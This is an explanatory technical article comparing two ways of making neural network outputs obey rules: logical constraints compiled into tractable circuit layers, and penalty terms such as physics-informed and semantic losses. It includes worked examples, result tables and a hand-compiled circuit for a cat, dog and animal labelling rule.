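# Enforcing logical rules on neural network outputs with tractable circuit layers, compared with physics penalty terms

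## What it means for a network's output to obey a rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a program runs it on examples, uses a loss function to measure how far each output is from the correct answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The trained network can be very accurate on average, but nothing in this procedure prevents an individual output that makes no sense, such as the labels "cat" and "not an animal" for the same photograph.

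People often know beforehand which outputs make no sense. A cat is an animal, a traffic light does not show red and green together, and a sealed tank does not gain mass. There are two main ways to put this knowledge into a network. One is to add a penalty to the loss when an output breaks a rule, as physics-informed neural networks do when they learn solutions to physical equations. The other is to build the rule into the network's last layer, so that the network cannot produce an output that breaks it. Tractable circuit layers do this for logical rules. They represent the rule as a circuit, which is a graph of sums and products, and use it to give every rule-breaking output a probability of exactly zero.

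The difference matters more when breaking a rule even once does serious harm. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends combinations of medicines and must never pair two that are dangerous together. One such pair ruins the whole recommendation, however good the system is on average. If a network only suggests tags for holiday photos, occasionally tagging a photo "cat" but not "animal" does little harm, and a penalty may be enough.

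### From scores to labels

Most classifiers have two parts. The first and much larger part turns the input into a list of numbers called the embedding. The second part, the last layer, computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, which can be any real number. It then converts these scores into probabilities.

How a network turns its raw scores into probabilities depends on the problem. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a picture that must show a cat, a chicken or a dog, with scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. These sum to 1, as they should when exactly one class applies. When several tags can apply to one picture, the chapter recommends a separate sigmoid for each tag, which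 turns a score *a* into the probability 1/(1 + e^(−a)) regardless of the other scores. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, by Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, calls this common design a "fully independent layer", because the probability of any combination of labels is the product of the separate probabilities.

Ahmed and colleagues use the example of three labels, cat, dog and animal, with the rule that cat implies animal and dog implies animal. Suppose a network's scores for a photograph are about 1.39 for cat, −0.85 for dog and −0.41 for animal. The sigmoid function turns these into probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. The usual way to get a yes or no from each probability is to compare it with a threshold, typically 0.5. Here that gives "cat, not dog, not animal", which breaks the rule that cat implies animal.

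Three yes/no labels have eight possible assignments, few enough to list with the probability that the separate sigmoids give to each.

| Cat | Dog | Animal | Probability | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084 | yes |
| no | no | yes | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.056 | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024 | yes |
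| yes | no | no | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144 | no |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096 | yes |

The rule allows five of the eight assignments, including "yes, yes, yes", since a photograph can contain both a cat and a dog. The three it forbids have a total probability of 0.516, and one of them is the most likely of all eight.

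Moving the threshold does little to fix this. Any threshold from 0.4 up to just under 0.8 still labels the photograph "cat" but not "animal". A lower threshold fixes this photograph but also adds labels to others. For thresholding to respect this rule at every setting, the animal probability would have to be at least as high as both of the others, and the layer does not enforce that.

More data could teach the network to score animal at least as high as cat, but it cannot solve a second problem. If a blurry shape is equally likely to be a cat or a cushion, the right output is 0.5 on "cat and animal" and 0.5 on "none of the three". Separate sigmoids with cat and animal both at 0.5 put 0.25 on "cat, not animal". Removing that 0.25 requires moving cat to 0 or animal to 1, and either change makes the network certain of something it should be unsure about. In *On the Independence Assumption in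 Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that networks that treat labels as independent cannot represent uncertainty over several valid options.

The softmax avoids this problem because it already enforces the rule that exactly one label is on. If we take the probabilities that separate sigmoids give to each combination of labels, remove every combination that breaks this rule, and rescale the rest to sum to 1, we get exactly the softmax. A circuit layer does the same for rules that are much harder to write down.

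Networks trained without constraints usually break logical rules on real structured outputs, which are predictions made of several interdependent labels. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) adds 243 handwritten logical rules to a dataset of driving videos in which each road user or traffic light has a box around it and some of 41 labels attached. It tests six video models trained on the data alone. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of the models' predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9, 99% did. Some of the violations at 0.9 probably come from predictions with too few labels, since one rule requires every box to contain at least one agent, but the violation rate was also high at low thresholds. One of the better detectors broke more rules than a weaker one, so accuracy was not a reliable guide to how often a model followed the rules.

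### Discrete rules and rules over real numbers

All the rules so far are discrete, meaning they concern labels that are on or off or that take one of a few values. The simplest are hierarchies, such as cat and animal, and exclusions, such as red and green. Rules can also describe whole objects. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a network marks which edges of a grid belong to a route, and the rule is that the marked edges form one unbroken path from start to finish. In another task, the labels represent a ranking, with one yes/no label for each pairing of an item and a position, and the rule is that together they form a valid order.

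Discrete rules have a finite number of possible assignments, so in principle a program could list the allowed ones. In practice the lists become too long. The 243 driving rules allow 4,985,868 label sets out of about two trillion. For a route across a 12 × 12 map, Ahmed and colleagues count roughly 10^43 ways to switch the labels on and off, of which about 10^10 are valid paths. Much of the work on circuits aims to avoid listing the allowed assignments.

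When a rule applies to real numbers, the allowed outputs cannot be listed. For example, a predicted speed must stay under a limit, or the mass flowing out of a reactor must equal the mass flowing in. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk over several time horizons, where the estimate should rise as the horizon gets longer. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a point that may lie anywhere in a square except inside a triangle cut out of it, a simplified version of a car that must not drive into an obstacle. Finding the total probability of the allowed region takes an integral instead of a sum. Computing that integral exactly is #P-hard even for fairly simple regions, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

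Differential equations are harder still, because the output is a whole function and the rule has to hold at every point. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, train a network to return the velocity of a fluid at any place and time. The velocity must satisfy Burgers' equation, a simplified equation of fluid motion. They measure the residual, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation, at 10,000 sampled points but not between them. Other physical rules concern a total. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) deals with quantities whose sum over the whole domain follows a conservation law.

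The rule about the square and the triangle is a logical formula that uses "and" and "or" to combine inequalities between real numbers. The real numbers make it hard, so the two groups don't quite divide into "logic" and "physics".

### Soft and hard constraints

A soft constraint is a rule whose violation adds to the training loss. This penalty shapes the weights during training but is not applied afterward, so the trained network may have learned to follow the rule well but can still break it on any given input. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) make this point for physical and safety rules in *HardNet++*, as Ahmed and colleagues do for logical ones. Even during training the rule need not hold, since the penalty is traded off against the rest of the loss.

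A hard constraint is a rule that every output satisfies by construction, whatever the input. It applies each time the network produces an output. A builder can include it during training, so that the weights adapt to it, or add it to a finished network as a correction step. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia et al.) notes that the correction step suits a company that has a black-box model and does not want to modify its internals. A builder can also train with a penalty and still correct the output.

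"Every output satisfies the rule" can mean different things, depending on what counts as the output. For Ahmed and colleagues, the output is the whole probability distribution, so any assignment that breaks the rule gets probability zero. For Konathala and colleagues, it is the final choice of labels. Their layer uses projection, which moves the network's probabilities to a nearby point where the winning value is an allowed one. In their worked example, the rule is that a shape is always yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. After the correction, yellow has 0.405 and the others 0.395 and 0.2. Yellow now wins, but the forbidden colours still hold almost 60% of the probability. This is harmless if someone only reads off the winner, but a serious problem if they draw random samples from the distribution or pass the probabilities to another program. For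 rules over real numbers, the claim can also mean that the output satisfies the rule to within a tolerance, because numerical methods stop when they are close enough. Goertzen and colleagues show that, under certain regularity conditions, their method can meet any chosen tolerance.

The word "soft" can also describe a rule that is itself uncertain, which causes confusion. Vergari's (2025) lecture slides, *logically-consistent deep learning via probabilistic circuits*, contrast the logical statement "if X is a bird, X flies" with the question of how likely a bird is to fly, where the rule is uncertain. In a soft constraint imposed by a penalty, the rule may be certain and only its enforcement loose.

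### How the two approaches developed

Attempts to put rules into neural networks are older than deep learning. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) traces them back to KBANN, a 1989 system that laid out a network's neurons and connections to match a set of hand-written rules. Those early rules linked input features to conclusions. Rules that link the outputs to one another became prominent later, for example in a 2014 image classifier by Deng and colleagues that was guaranteed to respect hierarchies and exclusions among its labels.

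Penalties became the dominant approach in the late 2010s. In November 2017, Xu and colleagues introduced the semantic loss for logical rules and Raissi and colleagues introduced physics-informed networks for differential equations, two of the most influential penalty methods. Penalties were easy to add to any network, and hard constraints did not seem worth the extra effort. Earlier that year, Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua (2017) had shown in *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* that hard constraints were computationally feasible, but their method did no better than existing soft-constraint methods.

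Layers with guarantees came back, first for narrow families of rules. A 2020 layer by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz handled label hierarchies. The semantic probabilistic layer, published by Ahmed and colleagues in 2022, is more general. It accepts any rule in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" over yes/no statements, provided that a program can compile the rule into a circuit of reasonable size. Kurscheidt and colleagues extended the idea to inequalities between real numbers in 2025. The projection layers of 2026, including those of Konathala and colleagues and of Goertzen and colleagues, are largely a response to the exact methods' limits on problem size or kind of rule.

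### What a builder has to settle

Someone who wants such a layer has several questions to answer, and the order matters because a bad answer to an early one wastes the work on the later ones.

1. What exactly is the rule, and does it hold without exception? Giunchiglia and colleagues left "pedestrians should cross at crossings" out of their driving rules because real pedestrians don't always do so.
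2. Can a program turn the rule into a circuit that is small enough to use? For cat, dog and animal this is trivial. For paths across a large map it may not be.
3. How do the network's internal numbers feed the circuit, and which loss trains the two together?
4. How does one get a single answer out of the resulting distribution?
5. What does the guarantee cover: the final labels, the probabilities, or a numerical tolerance?
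6. What does all this cost in preparation and in time per prediction, and would a penalty have done nearly as well?

If the rule concerns real numbers, difficulties begin with the second question. Kurscheidt and colleagues report that their kind of rule has no circuit representation with the properties needed for fast, exact computation, so they replaced the circuits with polynomials and a method for integrating them.

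## Training with a penalty for breaking the rule

A penalty lets a builder skip most of these questions, because there is usually no circuit to compile or layer to attach. The builder adds a term to the training loss that is zero when an output obeys the rule and grows as the output departs from it. This makes training harder, and the finished network is not guaranteed to obey the rule.

### The physics-informed loss

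Heat spreading along a thin rod is a simple example. The temperature *u* at position *x* and time *t* obeys the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x², where κ is the rate at which heat spreads through the material. Both ends stay at zero, and the temperature starts as a single smooth hump between them. Rombouts, Van Baelen and Karsmakers train a small network that takes *x* and *t* and returns *u* in *Constraint-Guided PINNs*. This problem has an exact solution, so they can measure the network's error directly.

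Toma, Ganapathisubramani and Symon (2026), in *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network*, write the loss as the sum of a physics term, a boundary term and a data term. For the rod this becomes:

L = λ_P · mean(r²) + λ_B · mean(e_B²) + λ_D · mean(e_D²)

Here *r* is the residual, ∂u/∂t − κ ∂²u/∂x², at sampled points inside the rod. The second term penalizes error at the two ends and at the starting moment, and the third penalizes the gap between the output and any measured temperatures. The builder chooses the penalty weights λ. Without measurements, the third term drops out and the network just solves the equation. The second term has to stay because a temperature of zero everywhere also satisfies the heat equation.

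One training step goes as follows.

1. The program draws sample points. Rombouts and colleagues use 1,024 in the interior, 128 at the ends and 128 at the starting moment.
2. The network computes *u* at each of them.
3. Automatic differentiation, the same technique that supplies gradients in ordinary training, gives the derivatives of *u* with respect to *x* and *t*.
4. The program computes the residuals and boundary errors, squares and averages them, and adds them up with their penalty weights.
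5. It computes the gradient of the total with respect to the network's own weights θ, and moves them a small step η in the opposite direction: θ_new = θ − η(λ_P ∇L_P + λ_B ∇L_B + λ_D ∇L_D).

Any rule with a usable gradient can replace *r* in these steps, even if it isn't an equation from physics.

### Why some violation remains

Suppose a network has two outputs, *a* and *b*, that are shares of a whole and must sum to 1, but the training data average 0.7 and 0.4. With squared error and a penalty of weight *w*, the loss is:

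(a − 0.7)² + (b − 0.4)² + w(a + b − 1)²

The violation is *v* = a + b − 1. At the minimum both derivatives are zero, so a = 0.7 − wv and b = 0.4 − wv. Adding these gives 1 + v = 1.1 − 2wv, so v = 0.1/(1 + 2w). The violation is 0.033 at w = 1, 0.0048 at w = 10 and 0.0005 at w = 100. It shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero. A hard constraint would return a = 0.65 and b = 0.35, the closest pair that sums to 1.

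A very large weight makes training slow. The loss curves 1 + 2w times more sharply when the sum of the outputs changes than when only their difference changes. A step small enough to be stable in the sharp direction makes almost no progress in the other direction. Even with the best fixed step size, reducing the initial error a hundredfold takes 7 steps at w = 1 and about 460 at w = 100.

When a network only solves an equation, with no noisy data, the true solution makes every loss term zero, so in principle the weights on the terms don't matter. In practice, a network of limited size can't match the solution exactly, and training stops before it reaches the minimum, so the weights determine how the remaining error is divided among the terms.

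The second cause of violations is that the penalty covers only the points where the program evaluates it. A residual of sin(10πx) is zero at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but its magnitude reaches 1 between them. If only those points are sampled, the penalty is zero. Drawing new points during training helps, and Rombouts and colleagues do so at every iteration. Lee, Korolev and colleagues (2026), in *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow*, also compute the residual at 100,000 candidate points every 5,000 steps and add 2,000 of them, favouring those where it is large. These methods don't work for a photo classifier, because the sampled points are the training photographs and nobody can sample the ones that users will upload in the future.

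When a model predicts a system's future step by step, small errors can also compound into physically impossible forecasts, as Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025) point out in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*. They make the same objection to methods that solve the constraint rigorously at each training step but leave the solver out of the deployed model.

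A low penalty isn't good evidence that the solution is right. In *A Systematic Analysis of Automatic Differentiation versus Discretization-based Constraints*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the flow in a box whose lid slides sideways, at increasing Reynolds numbers, which measure how strongly the fluid's momentum outweighs its viscosity. Above 400, the standard physics-informed network lost the essential features of the flow, even though its loss converged normally. In a test of air hitting a cylinder at eight times the speed of sound, one network reached much lower residuals than another but produced a worse solution, with the shock region badly smoothed out.

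### Competing gradients

The update in step 5 adds up several gradients, and one can be so large that the others have little effect. Lee and colleagues study slow, viscous flow past rows of small round obstacles, where the fluid must be at rest on every obstacle's edge. In their examples, the gradient of the equation term was 100,000 to a million times larger than that of the boundary term. Training therefore did little to enforce the boundary condition, and the network did not reproduce the fine pattern of flow between the obstacles.

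The usual remedy is to adjust the penalty weights during training. Lee and colleagues use GradNorm, which sets each term's weight to the sum of the sizes of all the gradients divided by the size of that term's own gradient. It recomputes the weights every few hundred steps and blends them with the old ones. The weighted gradients of all the terms are then about the same size, but the boundary weight becomes very large. An initial estimate put it at around 77,000, and the scheme later produced roughly the same value. This causes the same problem as w = 100 in the two-output example, on a much larger scale.

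Equal sizes also don't help if the gradients point in opposite directions. Lee and colleagues measure this with an alignment score. For two gradients, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With 64 obstacles and a penalised boundary, the score stayed near −0.7 throughout training while the error grew. With the boundary condition built into the network, the score was positive for the first 35,000 steps and errors fell below 5% within 10,000 steps.

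Building in the boundary was not enough by itself. Both of those models divided the domain into 576 overlapping patches, with a small network for each. A single large network with exact boundaries had an even better alignment score, close to 0.7, but it became less accurate as the number of obstacles grew. Lee and colleagues attribute its good score to a loss that had stopped improving, since the score does not depend on the size of the gradients. They also list other proposals for reducing conflict, including second-order optimisers, which use the curvature of the loss, and "gradient surgery", which removes the part of one gradient that points against another.

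Rombouts and colleagues avoid choosing a penalty weight. Their method, constraint-guided gradient descent, minimises the data error subject to the residual staying under a tolerance. At each step, if the network violates the constraint, the program adds a correction towards the allowed region. This correction is 1.5 times as large as the ordinary gradient, so it always outweighs it. Once 95% of the constraints hold, the program tightens the tolerance and continues training.

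They compare this with an ordinary penalty at five weights on four versions of the heat problem. The table gives the mean squared error on test points.

| Rod length | κ | Penalty, best weight | Penalty, worst weight | Constraint-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
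| 1 | 25 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The penalty does better than the new method on two of the four problems, and on the second it does so even with its worst weight. But the best weight changes from problem to problem, and on the last problem none of the five weights works well. The scale of the equation probably explains much of this. Each side of the heat equation is at most κπ²/L², where *L* is the rod's length. This maximum is 0.016 in the first problem and 247 in the last. The penalty squares these numbers, so the same weight has an effect over 200 million times stronger in the last problem than in the first.

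The constraint-guided method reached tolerances between about 0.03% and 0.07% of the size of the equation's terms in every problem, although the absolute tolerances were just as uneven, from 0.00001 in the first problem to 0.18 in the last. These results cover only a one-dimensional equation. The constraint is still soft in the sense used here, because the method acts only during training and the tolerances hold for only 95% of the test points.

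### Penalised against exact boundary conditions

Boundary conditions allow a fairly clean comparison of the two approaches, because a builder can often enforce them exactly by multiplying the network's output by a function that is zero on the boundary. Guo and colleagues train the same networks both ways, with identical settings and five random starts each. The table shows the relative error of the standard physics-informed network on the coarsest grid of points. For the box with the sliding lid, it shows the error in horizontal velocity.

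| Problem | Penalised boundary | Exact boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 0.0075 | 0.000067 | 110 |
| Mildly nonlinear equation | 0.0125 | 0.000023 | 540 |
| Stiff nonlinear equation | 0.057 | 0.0074 | 8 |
| Flow in a box with a sliding lid | 0.022 | 0.0097 | 2.3 |

Exact boundaries beat the penalty on every problem, but the margin varies widely. Guo and colleagues summarise the gain as several orders of magnitude, which is true of the two easy problems but not of the two hard ones, where the equation itself is the main source of error. They also did not tune the penalty runs, and they say that these runs do not represent the best a penalty can do. The comparison is therefore fair for someone who wants a method that works without tuning, but somewhat unfair for an expert who would tune the penalty weights.

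There is also a theoretical reason to expect a gap. For slow viscous flow, Lee and colleagues cite results showing that a small loss implies a small error, whether the boundary condition is penalised or enforced exactly. But the results guarantee an accurate velocity gradient (the velocity's rate of change from place to place) only when the condition is enforced exactly. This matters to engineers because the drag on an obstacle depends on the velocity gradient near its surface.

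### Semantic loss

A rule such as "cat implies animal" is either true or false of a set of labels, so it has no gradient. The semantic loss of Xu and colleagues instead uses the probability that the rule holds, which does have a gradient. This probability, Z, is the sum of the probabilities of all label assignments that satisfy the rule, computed from the network's separate label probabilities. Z is also called the weighted model count, and the loss is −ln Z.

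For the earlier photograph, with cat at 0.8, dog at 0.3 and animal at 0.4, we can compute Z without listing the assignments. Animal is on with probability 0.4, and then any combination of cat and dog is valid. It is off with probability 0.6, and then cat and dog must both be off. So Z = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.484, and the loss is 0.726. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) describes the loss as a measure of how surprising it would be to draw labels at random from these probabilities and get a valid set.

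The derivative of Z is 0.86 with respect to the animal probability, −0.42 for cat and −0.12 for dog. A training step therefore mostly raises the animal probability, lowers cat about half as strongly and barely changes dog. The rule does not determine whether the photograph really shows a cat, so that information has to come from the labelled data.

Xu and colleagues prove that the semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a few reasonable requirements. One is that making a rule stricter can never lower the loss, so two ways of writing the same rule give the same loss.

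Because the semantic loss needs no correct answers, it can also use unlabelled examples. Xu and colleagues test this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the rule that exactly one digit label is on. With 100 labelled images, the loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When every image had a label, it made almost no difference (99.34% without the loss and 99.36% with it). Much of the improvement with few labels probably comes from pushing the network towards confident answers, since an older method that does only that reached 96.3%.

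This push towards confidence can be wrong. The blurry shape from the previous section is equally likely to be a cat or a cushion, but the correct label probabilities still give a loss of 0.29, so the penalty pushes the network to be more certain than it should be.

The penalty can also be hard to compute during training. The sum is quick to compute for the exactly-one rule, but an arbitrary rule can allow an enormous number of assignments. Xu and colleagues then need automated reasoning, and the practical way to compute Z is to compile the rule into a circuit, as a circuit layer does. Using the exact semantic loss for a complicated rule therefore doesn't avoid compilation.

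### Fuzzy-logic losses

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum by treating each probability as a degree of truth and replacing "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. "Not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*. In product logic, "and" becomes multiplication (*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, 2026). *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) lists several alternatives, including Gödel logic, where "and" takes the smaller of the two values, and Łukasiewicz logic, where it adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. In each case, "or" follows from "and" and "not", since "*a* or *b*" means "not (not *a* and not *b*)".

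The computer evaluates the formula once, as written, which takes little compute no matter how many assignments the rule allows. But the result depends on how the formula is written. The table shows the results of applying three logics to three ways of writing the cat, dog and animal rule. The probabilities are the same as before, and "cat implies animal" is read as "not cat, or animal".

| How the rule is written | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Exact Z |
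|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat implies animal, and dog implies animal | 0.426 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.484 |
| Cat or dog implies animal | 0.484 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.484 |
| First version, with the cat clause written twice | 0.222 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.484 |

All three versions mean the same thing. Product logic is exact for the second because each label appears in it only once, so multiplying independent probabilities is correct. Writing the cat clause twice adds no information but cuts the product score nearly in half, raising the loss −ln(score) from 0.85 to 1.51.

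Gödel logic gives the same value for each wording here, but it scores "cat or not cat", which is always true, at 0.8. Its value for the whole rule is the animal probability, so training gets no signal about cat or dog. Xu and colleagues had to choose between encodings before they could run a fuzzy-logic baseline, because the result depended on the wording. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* reports from earlier work that product logic's gradients also fade as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, so training tends to blur rules that started out sharp.

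### Where a penalty is the better choice

Training can penalise violations of any rule with a usable gradient, including many rules that no one knows how to build into a layer. The shape of the domain alone can prevent an exact method. Guo and colleagues could build in all the boundary conditions for a square box, but they had to penalise some of them for a channel with a step in its floor.

A penalty also adds no computation at prediction time, since the finished network is the same size as one trained without the rule. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) illustrate the choice with an alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One design trains separate networks for alarm, burglary and earthquake, and penalises disagreement between them. After training, the alarm network can run alone, but it may contradict the other two.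 The other design computes the alarm from the burglary and earthquake predictions, so it always follows the rule, but each alarm prediction requires running both networks and the logic.

Finally, a penalty suits a rule that is only approximately true. If the true values of the two shares above are 0.7 and 0.4, they don't quite sum to 1 as the rule requires, and a hard constraint makes each output wrong by 0.05. A penalty with w = 1 makes each wrong by 0.033, and a smaller weight reduces the error further. Toma and colleagues describe an experiment by Steinfurth and others on airflow over a ramp, with plentiful measurements, in which predictions improved when the researchers sharply reduced the weight on the physics term.

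A network can also enforce some rules exactly and penalise departures from others. In their model of air flowing past a wing, Toma and colleagues make the air's speed exactly zero at the wing's surface, because that condition is not in doubt. They let the network correct the turbulence model, a standard approximation, where it disagrees with the measurements, and the loss penalises the size of the correction.

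## Writing the rule down and compiling it into a circuit

A circuit layer and the exact semantic loss both need a circuit that returns 1 for every set of labels the rule allows and 0 for all others. The builder translates the rule from a sentence into a logical formula, then compiles the formula into a circuit, mostly with software. The builder also has to catch errors in both steps.

### From a sentence to a formula

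The formula has one yes/no variable for each label, joined by "and", "or" and "not". With "cat implies animal" written as "not cat, or animal", the running rule is:

(not cat or animal) and (not dog or animal)

This is in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of labels or negated labels joined by "or". Many compilers expect this form.

Everyday sentences leave open details that a formula must specify. For example, "the animals are cats and dogs" could mean any of the following.

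| What the builder means | Clause to add | Allowed assignments out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs are animals | none | 5 |
| They are also the only animals in the photographs | not animal, or cat, or dog | 4 |
| No photograph shows both a cat and a dog | not cat, or not dog | 4 |
| Both of these extra conditions hold | both clauses | 3 |

As a hard constraint, the second reading makes it impossible to label a horse correctly.

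Rules about labels with several values need more preparation, because most compilers handle only yes/no variables. Each such label needs one variable for each value, plus clauses that make exactly one of them true. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) points out that these extra clauses enlarge the formula and complicate compilation. Its example is a 9 × 9 Sudoku, which has 81 cells and 810 rules that each require two cells to differ. The simplest yes/no encoding has 729 variables and 10,287 clauses.

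A formula can also refer to the network's input. In one path-finding task, Ahmed and colleagues remove some edges from each map, and the rule requires the predicted route to use only the edges that remain.

Propositional logic has no quantifiers such as "every". Vergari distinguishes it from first-order logic, which does, and from formulas that contain arithmetic. To compile the rule "every artist who influences someone is a person", a program first writes a copy of it for each pair of people in a fixed list. Ten people give 100 pairs, so the formula grows quickly. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) studies this way of turning a first-order rule and a finite set of objects into a circuit.

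### Inputs, products and sums

A circuit has three kinds of unit. Here, each input unit depends on one label and returns 1 if that label has a particular value and 0 otherwise, so "cat" and "not cat" have separate input units. A product unit multiplies its inputs. A sum unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and in a constraint circuit all the weights are 1. The value of the circuit is the value of its last unit.

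The obvious translation has two steps. First, rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to single labels, which is always possible and fast. Then replace each "and" with a product and each "or" with a sum. The running rule becomes:

(not cat + animal) × (not dog + animal)

This circuit correctly returns 0 for the three forbidden assignments, but for the five allowed ones it returns 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 instead of always returning 1. The 4 comes from an animal that is neither a cat nor a dog, which satisfies both halves of both clauses and so gives (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4. *Notebook on Logic Circuits*, a tutorial for cirkit, a library that runs circuits in PyTorch, shows the same fault in another formula, where the circuit returns 2 instead of 1. With the network's probabilities for the photograph as inputs, the circuit gives 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66, but the correct Z is 0.484.

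Knowledge compilation solves this by finding an equivalent formula whose translation gives exactly 1 or 0. The resulting circuit is usually larger than the original formula, but three properties make it useful.

### Decomposability, smoothness and determinism

A circuit is decomposable if the factors of each product share no labels. The sum of such a product over all assignments equals the product of the separate sums, so a program can sum at the inputs instead of listing assignments. The circuit above is not decomposable because both factors contain "animal", which is also why product logic gave the wrong Z for this wording of the rule.

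A circuit is smooth if all the branches of each sum depend on the same labels. Suppose we write the rule as "animal, or else no animal, no cat and no dog", leaving cat and dog out of the first branch because they can take any value there. To count the allowed assignments, we set every input unit to 1 and evaluate the circuit. This gives 1 + 1 = 2, although the first branch alone covers four assignments. Multiplying that branch by (cat + not cat) × (dog + not dog) gives the right count, 4 + 1 = 5. The cirkit library can make this repair automatically.

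A circuit is deterministic if no complete assignment makes two branches of the same sum non-zero. Determinism stops an allowed assignment from scoring 2 or 4.

| Task | Properties it needs |
|---|---|
| Sum over some or all labels in one pass | smooth, decomposable |
| Return exactly 1 for each allowed assignment, and so count them | smooth, decomposable, deterministic |
| Find the most probable assignment in one pass | smooth, decomposable, deterministic |
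| Multiply two circuits efficiently | both smooth and decomposable, and compatible with each other |

Determinism matters for the most probable assignment because the program finds it by replacing each sum with a maximum. If two branches both apply to an assignment, its true value is the sum of both branches, but the maximum keeps only one. Two circuits are compatible when they split their shared labels in the same way.

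### Compiling the example by hand

The rule is small enough to compile on paper.

1. Pick a label that settles a lot. "Animal" appears in both clauses.
2. Suppose animal is on. Both clauses hold whatever the other labels are, so cat and dog are free: animal × (cat + not cat) × (dog + not dog).
3. Suppose animal is off. The clauses shrink to "not cat" and "not dog": not animal × not cat × not dog.
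4. Add the two branches.

The circuit has all three properties. The factors of each product depend on different labels, both branches of the final sum cover all three labels, and the branches cannot both apply because one requires the animal label to be true and the other requires it to be false.

To compute Z, we replace each input unit with the network's probability for it:

0.4 × (0.8 + 0.2) × (0.3 + 0.7) + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.4 + 0.084 = 0.484

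Replacing each sum with a maximum gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224 for the first branch and 0.084 for the second. The most probable allowed assignment is therefore "cat, not dog, animal", the same result as listing all eight assignments.

With 100 kinds of animal instead of two, the rule would allow 2^100 + 1 assignments, but the same construction would need only about 100 small sums, two products and a final sum. Compilers rely on this kind of structure, and they also store the circuit for each sub-formula so they can reuse it when the sub-formula recurs. Some rules have little structure to exploit, and their circuits can grow exponentially.

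### Counting the same assignment twice

A builder might instead split the animal branch according to what the photograph shows, which is a cat, a dog or neither:

animal × [cat × (dog + not dog) + dog × (cat + not cat) + not cat × not dog] + not animal × not cat × not dog

A photograph with both a cat and a dog fits the first two cases, so the sum is not deterministic. With the network's probabilities, Z is 0.4 × (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.14) + 0.084 = 0.580. This exceeds the correct value of 0.484 by 0.096, the probability of "cat, dog, animal", because the sum counts that combination twice.

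This mistake is easy to miss because the circuit still returns 0 for every forbidden assignment, and the probabilities still sum to 1 after division by Z. But "cat, dog, animal" now has a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.20. The mistake can also make a semantic loss negative. If the network is certain of all three labels, Z is 2 and the loss is −ln 2, or about −0.69, so training rewards the network for predicting "cat" and "dog" together.

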